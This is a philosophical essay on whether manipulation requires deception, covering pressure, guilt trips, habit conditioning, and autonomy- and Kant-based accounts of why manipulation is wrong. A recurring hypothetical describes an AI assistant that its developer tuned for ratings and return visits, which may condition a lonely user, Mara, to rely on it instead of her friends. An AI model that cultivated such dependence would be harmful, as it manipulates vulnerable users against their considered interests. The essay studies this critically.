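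Fischer and Illies apply this view to a famous piece of propaganda. In 1990, before the Gulf War, a sobbing young woman called Nayirah told an informal congressional hearing that Iraqi soldiers had taken incubators from a Kuwaiti hospital and left the babies to die. She turned out to be the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States, and a public relations firm had organized the performance. Fischer and Illies say the story was fictitious, but they distinguish the lie from the manipulation, which was using her tears and the staging to affect how people felt about going to war.

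The Pleasurable-Ends Model also allows for deception without manipulation. One of Noggle's examples of a manipulator is a swindler who poses as a police officer and asks a woman to withdraw her savings. On this model, he has deceived her, but he hasn't manipulated her unless he also worked on her feelings. The model also seems to leave out a case that Barnhill describes, in which a politician overwhelms her audience with acronyms and unfamiliar programs and then offers one simple chart that explains it all. Barnhill counts this as manipulation that interferes with careful thinking without targeting emotion.

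A more common complaint is that the model covers too much. Suppose Nayirah's story had been true, and she had cried while telling it because she wanted people to help. She would still have made intervention more emotionally attractive to get people to support it, so the model implies that she would have manipulated them. Most of us would hesitate to call a survivor manipulative for describing a real atrocity this way. Noggle can avoid that conclusion because grief and anger would be fitting responses.

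The same problem comes up with everyday charm and encouragement. Fischer and Illies say that a shop owner manipulates people by decorating the shop attractively. They would presumably have to say the same about a coach who makes training fun so that the team turns up. Barnhill thinks you manipulate buyers if you bake cookies before they view your house, but that a bakery doesn't manipulate anyone by putting fresh cookies in an open window. This seems right, since a delicious smell is a good reason to buy a cookie but a bad one to buy a house. The Pleasurable-Ends Model can't distinguish the two cases, because the smell makes the purchase more attractive in both.

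Fischer and Illies accept much of this. They want a description of manipulation with no positive or negative connotations, and they say it won't always match ordinary usage. They regard a canteen's appealing display as manipulation whether it is used to sell fast food or healthy food. In their view, bypassing a person's reasoning isn't harmful in itself, because the person remains free to ignore the attraction.

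This position is consistent, but it makes the model less useful for deciding whether manipulation requires deception. If any deliberate change in how appealing something feels is manipulation, then sweetening porridge is manipulation without deception. Someone who holds that manipulators must deceive will reply that they never meant to include such cases. Guilt trips are much better evidence because people called them manipulation before they had a theory of it. And as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, even with a morally neutral definition, we still have to explain which cases are wrong and why.

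### Pressure and weakness

Fischer and Illies also discuss Fanny Dashwood, who talks her husband out of helping his half-sisters in Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. She does this partly by making disagreement so unpleasant that he prefers to give in. Other philosophers have built accounts of manipulation around cases like this, in which the manipulator makes one option worse.

Pressure makes refusal disadvantageous or unpleasant but still leaves the target a reasonable choice. In Faden, Beauchamp and King's example, a patient is under this kind of pressure when he takes a drug because his physician will be upset if he doesn't. He needn't have any false beliefs, since the physician really will be upset. His feelings needn't be inappropriate either, because it is reasonable to be uncomfortable about upsetting your doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that most writers who discuss pressure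 treat it as one form of manipulation among others.

But plenty of pressure isn't manipulative. A library that charges for late books puts pressure on readers to return them, but it isn't manipulating them. Rudinow, who invented the story about Jones, dealt with this by narrowing his definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he first said that people manipulate through deception, pressure or playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only if it targets a weakness that the manipulator thinks will leave the person unable to resist. His final definition mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

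This explains why people who know us well can be so good at manipulating us. Your grandmother, for example, may know that you can't bear to disappoint anyone. Fischer and Illies describe a weakness as a special fondness or desire, and say it makes us easier to manipulate because our feelings tend to guide us strongly there. Barnhill similarly restates her own theory to say that manipulating someone means making her give in to a weakness, which she defines as a trait or disposition that tends to make people fall short of ideals in ways that go against their own interests.

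Not everything a guilt tripper plays on is clearly a weakness. Caring about a lonely grandmother is a good trait, even though it makes a person easier to manipulate. Rudinow can reply that he requires only a *supposed* weakness, so the manipulator only has to treat your kindness as a way to get past your judgment.

A definition of the form "deception or playing on a weakness" still doesn't explain why we use one word for both. Noggle tries to explain this in his 2025 book with the Mistake Account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes. It defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief or emotion, but the theory also covers pressure, which according to Noggle works by producing akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. In 1996 he had been reluctant to call Rudinow's cases manipulation at all. He thought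 they involved changing the victim's circumstances, which he compared to herding cattle, while manipulation was more like riding a horse.

The teenager who nags for a phone may be an example of this. The parent has decided that the phone is a bad idea. After twelve days of nagging she still thinks so, but she buys it to get some quiet. Her irritation is a perfectly fitting response to the nagging, but the nagging worked by getting her to act against her own judgment.

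The philosopher Michael Cholbi has suggested that ego depletion explains how resistance wears down. On this theory, self-control draws on a limited supply that runs low with use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks depletion could lead targets to form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. But the psychological finding is in doubt. Large replications, in which many laboratories ran the same experiment, have found little or no effect. People do give in to nagging, but this isn't good evidence that their willpower has run out, since the parent may give in because she expects the teenager to start again tomorrow.

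If that is her reason, she may not be acting akratically. The Stanford Encyclopedia says it remains to be seen whether Noggle's claim about akrasia will convince people, and cites criticism by Cohen. One good reason to doubt the claim is that people can yield to pressure without acting against their own judgment. Before the nagging started, the parent thought it was best not to buy the phone. Now she has to weigh the phone against another month of nagging, and she may sensibly conclude that peace is worth the money. The patient may likewise be right that a good relationship with his doctor matters more than avoiding a drug he has doubts about.

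Noggle could reply that the parent's new judgment is itself a mistake because she gives too much weight to immediate relief. Many parents probably do make this mistake, but not everyone who gives in to pressure does. If a friend really will end a twenty-year friendship unless you cancel a trip, canceling may be the right decision, but the threat still looks like emotional blackmail.

Barnhill describes these cases as manipulating a situation rather than manipulating a person. Suppose you don't want to go on a family camping trip, and while you are discussing it, your partner calls out to the children to ask who wants to go. They cheer, and you agree because you don't want to disappoint them. You have responded sensibly to the situation, but your partner created it to get this response. Barnhill admits that she has no single theory that covers both kinds of manipulation.

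The Mistake Account fits manipulation of a person much better than manipulation of a situation. Noggle could refuse to call the camping case manipulation, but then he would have the same problem as Bělohrad, who had to redescribe seduction and nagging to save his theory. It seems better to accept that some emotional pressure works on people who are thinking clearly. These cases are also the hardest for anyone who thinks manipulation requires deception, because the target needn't be wrong about anything, including how she ought to feel.

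### Giving, withholding and attaching conditions to comfort

Comfort can work in any of these ways, depending on how a person uses it. Suppose Mara cried at a dinner party and now thinks she ruined everyone's evening. A friend tells her, truthfully, that nobody minded, and she feels better. Her relief fits the facts, so on Noggle's account the friend has not manipulated her.

Suppose that Mara said something cruel to another guest, so some guilt would be fitting. The friend says only true things, but he talks only about how hard her year has been, until her guilt is gone and she no longer thinks about apologizing. If he knows that she ought to feel some guilt, Noggle's account implies that he is manipulating her, however kind he sounds. Barnhill would also ask whether losing one's guilt in this way is typically bad for a person. It often is, because people who don't apologize lose friends.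 On the Pleasurable-Ends Model, it matters whether he is comforting her to make something more attractive, such as spending time with him. If he is, and it works, Fischer and Illies would call it manipulation without necessarily objecting to it.

Withholding comfort is usually innocent. Mara's friend might be asleep when she calls, or too tired to talk. It becomes pressure when he would normally be kind to her but turns cold to make her give in about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists threats to sulk or withdraw friendship as manipulative tactics. But a friend can also go quiet because Mara has hurt him. She may feel just as bad then, though he isn't trying to get anything from her.

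Conditional comfort gives the person offering it more control. If he is warm when Mara agrees with him and distant when she doesn't, she loses the comfort by disagreeing, and the loss is greater the more she relies on him. So months of comfort he gave freely can make a later condition much harder to refuse. He may never state the condition, but she could learn it from how he treats her, which begins to look like conditioning.

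Mara's AI assistant, as described so far, puts no conditions on its kindness. It is as kind to her after a week away as it was before, so if she refuses to talk to it, she loses only the comfort of that conversation. That would change if it became curt whenever she had spent the weekend with friends. Without anything like this, pressure accounts give us little reason to say that anyone is manipulating her. Trickery accounts might, but to apply them we would need to know whether her relief fits what has happened in her life. We can't learn this from the transcripts alone, because they contain only her own account of events such as a quarrel with a friend.

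## Manipulation through conditioning and habit

A habit can't be false like a belief or unfitting like an emotion. Someone who bites her nails, for example, isn't making a mistake about anything. So if one person can train another to do something just by rewarding it, this looks like the clearest case of manipulation without deception. But parents, teachers and coaches also train people's habits, and hardly anyone calls them manipulators for it.

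### How a habit forms

Most of the habits relevant to manipulation come from operant conditioning, in which a reward strengthens a person's response to a cue. Classical conditioning instead attaches a reflex-like reaction to a cue, as when the sound of a dentist's drill makes someone tense up.

*Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) describes how app designers use operant conditioning. A notification light only works as a cue when the phone is in sight, so designers try to turn a feeling such as boredom or stress into a cue. They also make the response as easy as possible, which is why streaming services play the next episode automatically. The reward works best when it is unpredictable. People who have been rewarded for every response soon stop responding when the rewards stop, but those who have been rewarded only some of the time continue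 for much longer. Someone scrolling through short videos never knows whether the next one will make her laugh. The time she has already spent on the app gives her another motive to continue.

A simple formula illustrates the effect of repetition. Let H be the strength of a habit, from 0 (no habit) to 1 (as strong as it can get), and let t be the number of rewarded repetitions so far:

H(t+1) = H(t) + a(1 − H(t))

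Each repetition closes a fixed fraction, a, of the remaining gap between the current strength and the maximum of 1. Starting from zero, the strength after t repetitions is 1 − (1 − a)^t. If a is 0.05, the strength is about 0.40 after 10 repetitions, 0.79 after 30 and 0.95 after 60. The first repetition adds 0.05 and the thirty-first only about 0.01, so most of the change happens early.

The value 0.05 is only an illustration. With a = 0.01, sixty repetitions would give a strength of just 0.45. The formula leaves out forgetting and missed rewards. It also ignores whether the person still wants the reward, which matters a great deal.

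### Habit or preference?

Someone who buys coffee at the same place every morning may have a habit, or she may just like the coffee. Psychologists try to tell the two apart with the outcome-devaluation test. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain how it works with rats:

1. The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
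2. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, and the experimenter counts how often it presses. No pellets arrive during this test, so the rat can't learn anything new from the results.

Rats moderately trained to press a lever for food press less once they no longer want the food, but rats trained extensively keep pressing. If people behaved this way too, a manipulator could train someone to work for something she doesn't want, without telling her anything.

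This has been surprisingly hard to show in people. When de Wit and colleagues wrote, only one experiment had found that longer training makes people less sensitive to a reward's devaluation. In that 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, 31 participants learned to press keys for two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had trained for one.

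De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect five times between 2011 and 2016, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to press foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that it would get no more shocks. If longer training had created a habit, the 99-trial group should have been more likely to keep pressing the pedal for the safe wrist, but it wasn't. A version with loud noises, a different task with rewards, and two attempts to repeat the snack experiment also failed to show that more training makes stronger habits.

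Four laboratories then ran a joint study, which Pool and colleagues report in *Determining the effects of training duration*. Again, the amount of training had no clear overall effect. But most participants in both the short and long training groups kept responding for the snack after eating their fill of it. Pool and colleagues suggested the task might create habits so quickly that further training adds nothing.

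Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose a more ordinary explanation, that many participants still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat their winnings immediately, so they might have been saving them for later, or they might have pressed the keys out of boredom. The researchers therefore used money instead of snacks and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Among 107 students, the amount of training still made no difference, but most now behaved as people pursuing a goal would. Habit-like behavior was more common among those who had misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalyzed the earlier data and found that habit-like behavior there also depended on how well the devaluation had worked. Their explanation is more convincing, because it would be odd for a habit to reach full strength after a single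 day.

The other standard test reverses the connection between action and reward, so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) also failed to detect habit induction with this test, as they report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, by contrast, describes a game-like phone app that did produce habits, and longer training made them stronger. But the more engaged participants, who got more training and more rewards, were more likely to stop responding once the reward lost its value. People also show habits when experimenters force them to respond very quickly, but the same people act on their goals when they have more time.

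These results are consistent with people having habits. Many of us have thrown a tea bag where the bin used to be, and people have years to acquire habits outside the laboratory. But repetition is poor evidence that someone is acting against her own wishes, because a person who has opened an app a thousand times may have wanted to open it every time. The findings about speed also suggest that a designer who wants people to act out of habit should leave them little time to think between the cue and the response, for example by playing the next episode automatically.

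### Motives that people don't care about

The philosopher Eric Cave writes about what he calls motive manipulation. Suppose you have persuaded me to go to a play that I don't want to see. I know that you compulsively check the stove, so I trigger that compulsion when we are halfway to the theater. We go back and miss the opening.

Cave (2007, 2014) distinguishes a person's concerns, the things she consciously cares about, from her other motives, such as this compulsion. I manipulate your motives when, without force, threats or fraud, I use one of these other motives to make you act differently from how you would have acted, given your circumstances and how you had ranked your concerns. I might do this by asking "Did you turn off the stove?", though a defender of the strict view might say that this would deceive you, because I would be pretending to be worried. Talking about what you cooked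 for lunch might get the same result without that pretence.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cave's theory also covers "crude behavioral conditioning". On this theory, Skinner's students would be manipulating his motives, because he cares about giving his lecture but presumably not about standing in the hallway.

Cave thinks motive manipulation is wrong because it violates a principle he calls Modest Autonomy, which says we shouldn't threaten a person's capacity to manage her concerns. That capacity includes her ability to add new concerns, drop or reorder old ones, and try to act on them. The principle doesn't protect her from failure. If I open a hot dog stand across from yours, I may cost you a lot of money, but you are just as able as before to decide what matters to you and pursue it. Motive manipulation, by contrast, can set people's motives against their concerns,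 and severe conflicts between the two could cripple their ability to manage those concerns.

Cave's explanation accounts for the wrongness of some habit training better than others. Missing the start of a play or giving one lecture from a hallway doesn't damage your capacity to manage your concerns, but a habit that takes up every evening might. It also explains less when the habit changes what a person cares about. Suppose a betting company trains a man to gamble every weekend. At first he wishes he were saving the money, but after a year he cares more about gambling than about his savings. He no longer feels any conflict, but this doesn't seem to make the company's behavior any better.

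The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that manipulation in general can't be defined as completely bypassing someone's reasoning, because guilt trips and nagging don't do that. This is a good objection to a general definition, but Cave never claimed that all manipulation works this way.

Cave also sets aside cases in which someone uses an unconscious motive to help a person pursue her own concerns. Suppose your taxes are due on Monday, and I know that you tidy compulsively before visitors come. I invite myself over on Saturday so that you will clear your desk and find the forms. Cave would still count this as manipulation, but not as a violation of Modest Autonomy, because it leaves your concerns intact.

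### A person as a network of habits

Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2023), in *Personal Autonomy and (Digital) Technology*, base autonomy on habits. They belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which studies the mind as something a creature does with its body and surroundings rather than only in its head. On their view, our habits form networks, which are the basis for more complex kinds of autonomy. Cycling to work, for example, might help someone sleep well, which might help her get up in time to cycle. Technology affects our autonomy directly by making some of these networks easier to act on and others harder. They think many current technologies diminish autonomy, such as "dark patterns", interface designs that steer people towards choices that suit the company.

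A habit also depends on its surroundings. In an example from González de la Torre and colleagues, a man who has always smoked at home finds it harder to do so after his daughter is born, and over time he may lose the habit. Design can also strengthen a habit. Each time someone opens a video app when she faces a blank document, she strengthens her habit of avoiding work, and her writing doesn't get done. On this theory, a habit is bad when it endangers the whole network of habits that makes someone who she is.

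This theory can explain what is wrong with the betting company even after the man no longer feels conflicted. Gambling might have displaced his Saturday football, his visits to his mother and the friendships that depended on them. The explanation doesn't require him to have a false belief or to secretly want to stop.

But good changes can disrupt the network too. A new baby disrupts many of her parents' routines, and a man who gives up drinking may also have to spend most of his evenings differently and stop seeing some of his friends. To explain why these changes are good while the gambler's is bad, we need to know which habits are worth keeping, and we can't learn that from the network alone. The theory also applies to bad habits that nobody planned, so it is more useful for explaining how a habit harms someone than for deciding whether anyone manipulated her.

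### Desires that advertisers create

People were arguing about trained desires long before apps existed. Suppose a soft drink company spends twenty years running ads that show people laughing on a beach, holding its cans, but make no claims about the drink. If the campaign works, seeing the can gives viewers a pleasant feeling and they buy one, whether or not they believe it will bring them the fun shown in the ads.

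The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" in 1958. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia, he compared the consumer to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and kitchenware or orange squash the next. Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people or undermines their autonomy. Roger Crisp argued in 1987 that uninformative advertising can be manipulative. In 1997, Michael Phillips collected a large body of evidence and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that critics of advertising vastly overestimate its power.

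Arrington and Crisp disagree less than they might seem to, since something can be possible but rare. Psychologists would have to establish how often advertising creates strong desires, and Phillips's evidence suggests that the demons in Galbraith's comparison are more powerful than advertising. But even if advertisers could create desires this easily, the desires wouldn't necessarily be objectionable. Most of our tastes come from sources we didn't choose, such as our parents' cooking. Galbraith's comparison persuades us because we imagine that the man would get rid of his passions if he could. Someone who saw the plans for the advertising campaign and was still glad that he had come to like silk shirts would have little reason to complain.

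### Training, teaching and coaching

Noggle denies that conditioning is manipulative in itself. If a psychologist conditions a patient to have desires that fit what the patient believes he has reason to do, Noggle calls this therapy. Skinner's students used the same method to give him a desire that didn't fit his reasons. (Noggle adds that this assumes it really was conditioning. If Skinner had come to believe that his lectures were clearer near the door, the students would have worked through his beliefs instead.)

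This is a good start, but Noggle judges the fit by the influencer's own standard, which gave the wrong result for self-serving people like Egon. We might try four other ways of separating manipulative training from teaching, coaching or an app that someone has chosen to use.

**Consent.** Someone who sets an app to get her to stretch every afternoon has asked for the training, which largely explains why the app's maker isn't manipulating her. But training can be innocent without consent, as when parents teach a four-year-old to look both ways before crossing the road. It also matters what a person has agreed to. Someone who installs a language app agrees to learn Spanish. A year later, she may be opening it at midnight for a thirty-second exercise just to keep her streak, while learning hardly any Spanish. Her original consent doesn't obviously cover this. We could ask her now whether she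 wants to continue, but the habit may be part of the reason she says yes.

**Reversibility.** How long a habit lasts doesn't show whether it resulted from manipulation. Looking both ways is a hard habit to break, as parents hope it will be, but teaching it isn't manipulation. Skinner's students did manipulate him, yet he would probably have drifted back to his desk if they had started paying attention wherever he stood, though this would have taken longer if they had rewarded him only some of the time. Reversibility has more to do with how much damage the training can do. If a trainer isn't sure that someone will be glad of a habit, he has a good reason to make sure she can drop it.

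**Whose ends the habit serves.** To judge whether habit training is manipulative, it is more useful to ask what the trainer would do if the habit stopped being good for the person than to ask whether the trainer benefits. Most trainers do benefit. Teachers draw a salary, and a dentist who gets his patients used to regular check-ups profits from every visit. A decent running coach tells an injured runner to stay at home, even if the coach loses the fee.

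In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, Klenk describes a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do something and makes no effort to show her what reasons she has to do it. A teacher who drills her pupils in multiplication, by contrast, can usually tell them what it is for. Klenk also claims that someone who intends to maximize a behavior cannot also intend to reveal reasons for it. This is too strong, since a doctor may want as many people as possible to get vaccinated and think the best way is to explain the benefits. Still, someone who trains people with rewards can get the behavior he wants without mentioning their reasons for it, and he has little incentive to mention them if he measures his success only by how often the behavior occurs.

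His definition also counts a mother as a manipulator if she promises her son chocolate for going to bed. This seems harsh, because she has openly given him a reason. We also can't identify every manipulator by asking whose ends a habit serves. Barnhill's nurse, for example, may be manipulating her patient even though she flirts with him for the sake of his health.

**Endorsement.** Finally, we can ask whether the person would keep the habit if she saw how she acquired it. The woman with the stretching app would, and so would most people who learned as children to look both ways, but Galbraith's consumer wouldn't. This test fits the idea that people govern their own lives when they act on motives they could endorse. It also allows for people who acquire a good habit by accident, or from someone who never explained it.

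But training can affect the judgment that the test relies on. Suppose a woman's partner has for years been warm to her whenever she stays home and cold whenever she goes out. If you showed her the pattern, she might say she has always preferred staying in. Her answer would be more reliable after a few months away from him, or after a long talk with friends who knew her before the relationship.

The test also gives strange results when used to decide what counts as manipulation. A man who still wishes at forty that his childhood piano teacher had never made him practice wasn't necessarily manipulated. If a wife secretly trains her husband to stop smoking by being affectionate whenever he has gone a day without a cigarette, he may be delighted when he finds out. It still seems natural to say that she manipulated him, though he may not think she wronged him. Endorsement is therefore a better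 guide to whether training was wrong than to whether it was manipulative. Consent is useful because it lets people say beforehand which habits they want.

### The lecturer and Mara

Skinner's students conditioned him without his consent, for their own amusement. As a psychologist who studied conditioning, he might have admired the experiment without endorsing the habit, since someone who wants to teach has no reason to lecture where half the class can't see him.

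Suppose the students had instead looked up and nodded whenever he spoke clearly. The method would have been just as secret, but he would probably have wanted to keep the habit. We might still call this manipulation, though he would have much less reason to object. Audiences often do something similar to comedians, without planning it, by laughing at some jokes and not others.

If someone had told Skinner about the hallway, he would have understood the trick at once, but losing the habit might have taken longer. The laboratory evidence suggests that he could usually have stopped himself when paying attention, but the experiments on speed suggest that he might have drifted towards the door again while answering a difficult question.

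Mara's evenings with her AI assistant meet the conditions for a habit. She feels lonely, opens the assistant and feels better, and she has done this about ninety times. The formula gives her habit a strength of 0.99 if a = 0.05 but only 0.60 if a = 0.01, and nobody knows which value is right for her. We would learn more by watching what she does after a good evening with friends, when she doesn't need comforting. If she opens the assistant anyway and can't say why, it is probably a habit, but if she opens it only when she is lonely at midnight and her friends are asleep, she may just prefer it to lying awake.

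The four tests don't settle Mara's case either. She agreed to use an assistant, but nobody asked her whether she wanted to turn to it before her friends. We don't know how easily she could stop. The developer tuned the assistant to get higher ratings, so it may have trained her without trying to, as an audience trains a comedian. The developer would be more like Skinner's students if it had measured how often people came back and kept whatever made them return. We would also want to know what the developer would do if it learned that users like Mara were calling their friends less.

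If Mara could see how the past three months had gone, she might say that the assistant got her through the terrible nights after the divorce. But she might also say that she never decided to stop calling her friends, and wish that someone had pointed out that she had stopped.

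## What is wrong with influence that says nothing false

If deceptive manipulation is wrong because it deceives people, Noggle asked in 1996, what makes other manipulation wrong? Harm is the most obvious answer, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers, if any, think that manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does, though harm can make it worse. A guilt trip can spoil a weekend and a gambling habit can ruin a family, but people sometimes also object to an influence that did them good. Governments and employers use "nudges", small changes in how they present a choice, to steer people toward better decisions. The fact that a nudge makes people healthier doesn't settle whether it wrongfully manipulates them.

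Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives a more general argument based on welfare. Manipulators substitute their own choices for those of the people affected. If people usually know their own lives best, manipulation will tend to make them worse off. But this argument gives us little reason to object when the manipulator does know better.

Suppose Mara's case involved no harm. Since she started talking to her AI assistant, she has slept better and seen her friends as often as before, and nothing it told her has led her to a false conclusion. But she opens it every night because its developer worked out what soothes people like her and tuned it to do more of that. If anything is wrong with this, neither deception nor harm can explain it.

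### Endorsing a motive and acquiring it

Many philosophers would say that manipulation damages autonomy. Whether it does depends on what autonomy requires, and in particular whether it matters where a person's motives came from.

In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt distinguished people's ordinary desires from their desires about which desires should move them. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving. If he lights one anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't identify with. Another smoker may be content to act on the same craving. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his idea also suggests a theory of autonomy, in which people govern their own lives when they act on desires they are content to be moved by.

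This theory considers only the structure of a person's mind at the time she acts. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, discusses the objection that a manipulated person could have the right structure too. A thorough enough manipulator could give her both the desire and her contentment with it.

Gerald Dworkin had a similar theory of autonomy, but he added that a person's endorsement of her desires must not itself result from manipulation or deception. This condition deals with the thorough manipulator. But if we have to know whether someone was manipulated before we can say whether she is autonomous, we can't explain what is wrong with manipulation by saying that it reduces autonomy.

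John Christman argued in 1991 that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how she came to have it. Roughly, it is her own if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it, as long as nothing prevented her from reflecting clearly. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, illustrate this kind of theory with indoctrination, which stops people from judging a doctrine in light of their other beliefs and feelings.

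The two kinds of theory can imply different things about Mara. Suppose she wants to talk to the assistant every night and is glad that she wants to. On Frankfurt's theory, the desire is fully hers. Suppose also that she would have closed her account in the first week if someone had shown her how the developer was using her moods to bring her back. Christman's test then implies that the desire isn't fully hers, even if she is happy with it now.

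The two theories can also disagree in the opposite direction. Perhaps Mara would have accepted all of this in the first weeks after her divorce, when she needed someone to talk to at three in the morning. Now she would rather be asleep, and she dislikes how quickly she reaches for her phone. On Frankfurt's theory, she is acting on a desire she doesn't identify with. Christman's test seems to count the desire as hers, because she wouldn't have objected to acquiring it.

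Christman's test gives the better answer in the first case. If being content now were enough, the betting company that trained a man to gamble would be blameless once it had trained him not to mind. But the test depends on what Mara would have done, and it isn't obvious whether to consider her as she was three months ago or as she is now. Back then she might have agreed to anything that made the nights easier, and the assistant may since have changed what she thinks is worth objecting to.

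In the harmless version of her case, the historical view can support a complaint only if she would have resisted. If she would have carried on without objecting even after the developer explained everything on the first night, she lost no autonomy under either theory.

### Does manipulation take away a choice?

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the wrongness of manipulation has relatively little to do with autonomy. Her argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes it, has two parts:

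1. Manipulation doesn't deprive people of the ability to choose. It usually relies on that ability, because the manipulator wants the target to choose something.
2. An autonomous person wouldn't rationally reject all manipulation, because much of it is benign and some of it is valuable. Buss's main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate in ways we could fairly call manipulative.

The first part seems to prove too much, since a man who hands his wallet to a mugger has also made a choice. Buss could answer that the mugger took away the option of keeping both his wallet and his safety, whereas manipulation typically leaves people's options unchanged. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz agrees that manipulation doesn't interfere with a person's options, but says it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". If governing your own life includes governing how you make up your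 mind, you can lose some autonomy without losing any options.

In a related reply, the encyclopedia suggests that false information, other faulty states of mind and pressure can all make it harder for people to achieve the ends they have chosen, which can reasonably be called a loss of autonomy. This explains what is wrong with your grandmother's guilt trip if you had decided to rest that weekend and you go to the train station out of excessive guilt. It doesn't help with the harmless version of Mara's case, because she has no faulty beliefs and is probably achieving more of her ends now that she sleeps.

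A defender of autonomy can answer the second part of Buss's argument by saying that manipulation isn't wrongful if an autonomous person would accept it. This seems right about flirting, but it leaves open how much a person has to understand about an influence before her acceptance counts. A woman might enjoy a suitor's carefully timed silences, but enjoy them much less after learning that he had paid a consultant to time them.

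Manipulation can also protect autonomy. Suppose a woman has decided, after long thought, to leave an abusive partner. Later she is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend probably did the right thing, but helping her in some other way seems better. Philosophers call the manipulation pro tanto wrong, meaning that there was a real moral reason against it, which other reasons outweighed.

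The autonomy account has to explain what that reason was, given that the friend left the woman more autonomous than before. One answer is that he reduced her autonomy for an evening to protect it for years. This is a good answer if he did reduce it that evening, but Buss would deny that he did, because she still made her own choice.

Klenk and Hancock also think, against Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, that manipulation needn't reduce autonomy. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation can lead people to pursue ends they haven't chosen or to act for reasons that aren't authentically their own. Klenk and Hancock object that this treats manipulation as guaranteeing a loss of autonomy, the way being a bachelor guarantees being unmarried. They think the connection is more like that between bottles and plastic, since many bottles are plastic but you have to check whether a particular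 one is.

Klenk and Hancock imagine an app called Breakthrough, which its inventor designed to free people from social expectations. It reminds users of their goals, points out where convention may have shaped them and prompts users to reconsider. A user named Cordula uses it constantly. She drops several old friends, whose company now seems merely conventional to her, and trains for a triathlon. She has reflected on these changes and endorses them. Klenk and Hancock think that she is autonomous according to the leading theories, but that the app still seems to have manipulated her.

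This isn't very convincing. Cordula chose an app whose whole purpose was to make her rethink her life, and we may be uneasy about her only because we think she was wrong to give up her friends. Klenk and Hancock's other argument is better. Whenever someone endorses what she is doing, we can ask what led her to endorse it, and then what led to that. Nobody has examined every step, so a theory of autonomy that real people can satisfy can't require them to. A manipulator may have acted at one of the steps it leaves out.

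If they are right, we can't show that an app reduces its users' autonomy just by showing that it manipulates them. We would need evidence about the users, such as whether they can still give up the app when they have a reason to.

### People as things to operate

An influence can insult you even if it does you no harm and leaves you free to choose. Claudia Mills's 1995 explanation is that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" rather than as justifications. He wants to know what will move you, and a bad reason may work as well as a good one. Her explanation is close to Immanuel Kant's idea that we must not treat people as mere things. The philosopher Thomas Hill has connected Kant's duty of respect to reasoning with people rather than manipulating them.

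On this explanation, even pleasant and harmless influence can be wrong. Even if everything the assistant told Mara was true and did her good, she could complain that the developer cared about her reasons only as a way to get her to come back. Mills might not call this manipulation, because she defined manipulators as people who pass off bad reasons as good ones. But her remark about levers applies even when the reason is good.

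Relying on Kant is risky because his idea of a rational agent is very intellectual. If respecting people meant appealing only to their intellect, we would have to give up every appeal to emotion, including the vivid description of starving children that Noggle counted as innocent. A defender can reply that feelings often help us notice reasons. Someone who describes the children because their hunger is a reason to help still treats you as able to respond to reasons.

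It also matters whether someone has agreed to be treated this way. A surgeon operates on an unconscious patient almost as a mechanic works on a car, but she doesn't disrespect him, because he consented. Likewise, someone who asks a friend to say whatever will get her onto the plane has invited him to use some kinds of influence besides giving her good reasons. Mara hasn't obviously agreed to that by agreeing to use an assistant.

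Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, writes that the dominant view of manipulation, if there is one, is that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert people's rational capacities. Massimo Renzo, in a 2025 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, thinks instead that manipulators need those capacities. On his account, a manipulator interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Either way, the manipulator's plan depends on her own deliberation.

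Renzo also discusses manipulation in war, where governments sometimes present a war fought for financial or strategic advantage as a response to a threat. Citizens who support such a war may reason sensibly about self-defense, and the government relies on their doing so. That example involves deception, but a manipulator can rely on the target in this way without it. When Jack reminded Jill of the layoffs to win the argument about the holidays, he relied on her ability to take a real danger seriously. A guilt trip relies on the target's conscience and would not work on someone without one.

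Renzo argues that manipulating someone is an especially clear way of using them as a mere means, because the manipulator uses the capacity that Kant thought demands respect. His argument also explains why being manipulated can feel worse than being pushed aside, since the manipulator got you to do his work for him.

Renzo argues that this holds even when the manipulator is trying to help. The nurse who flirts with her patient wants him to recover, and presumably he wants that too. But she is still imposing an end on him, namely that he reach his goal, and isn't treating him as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

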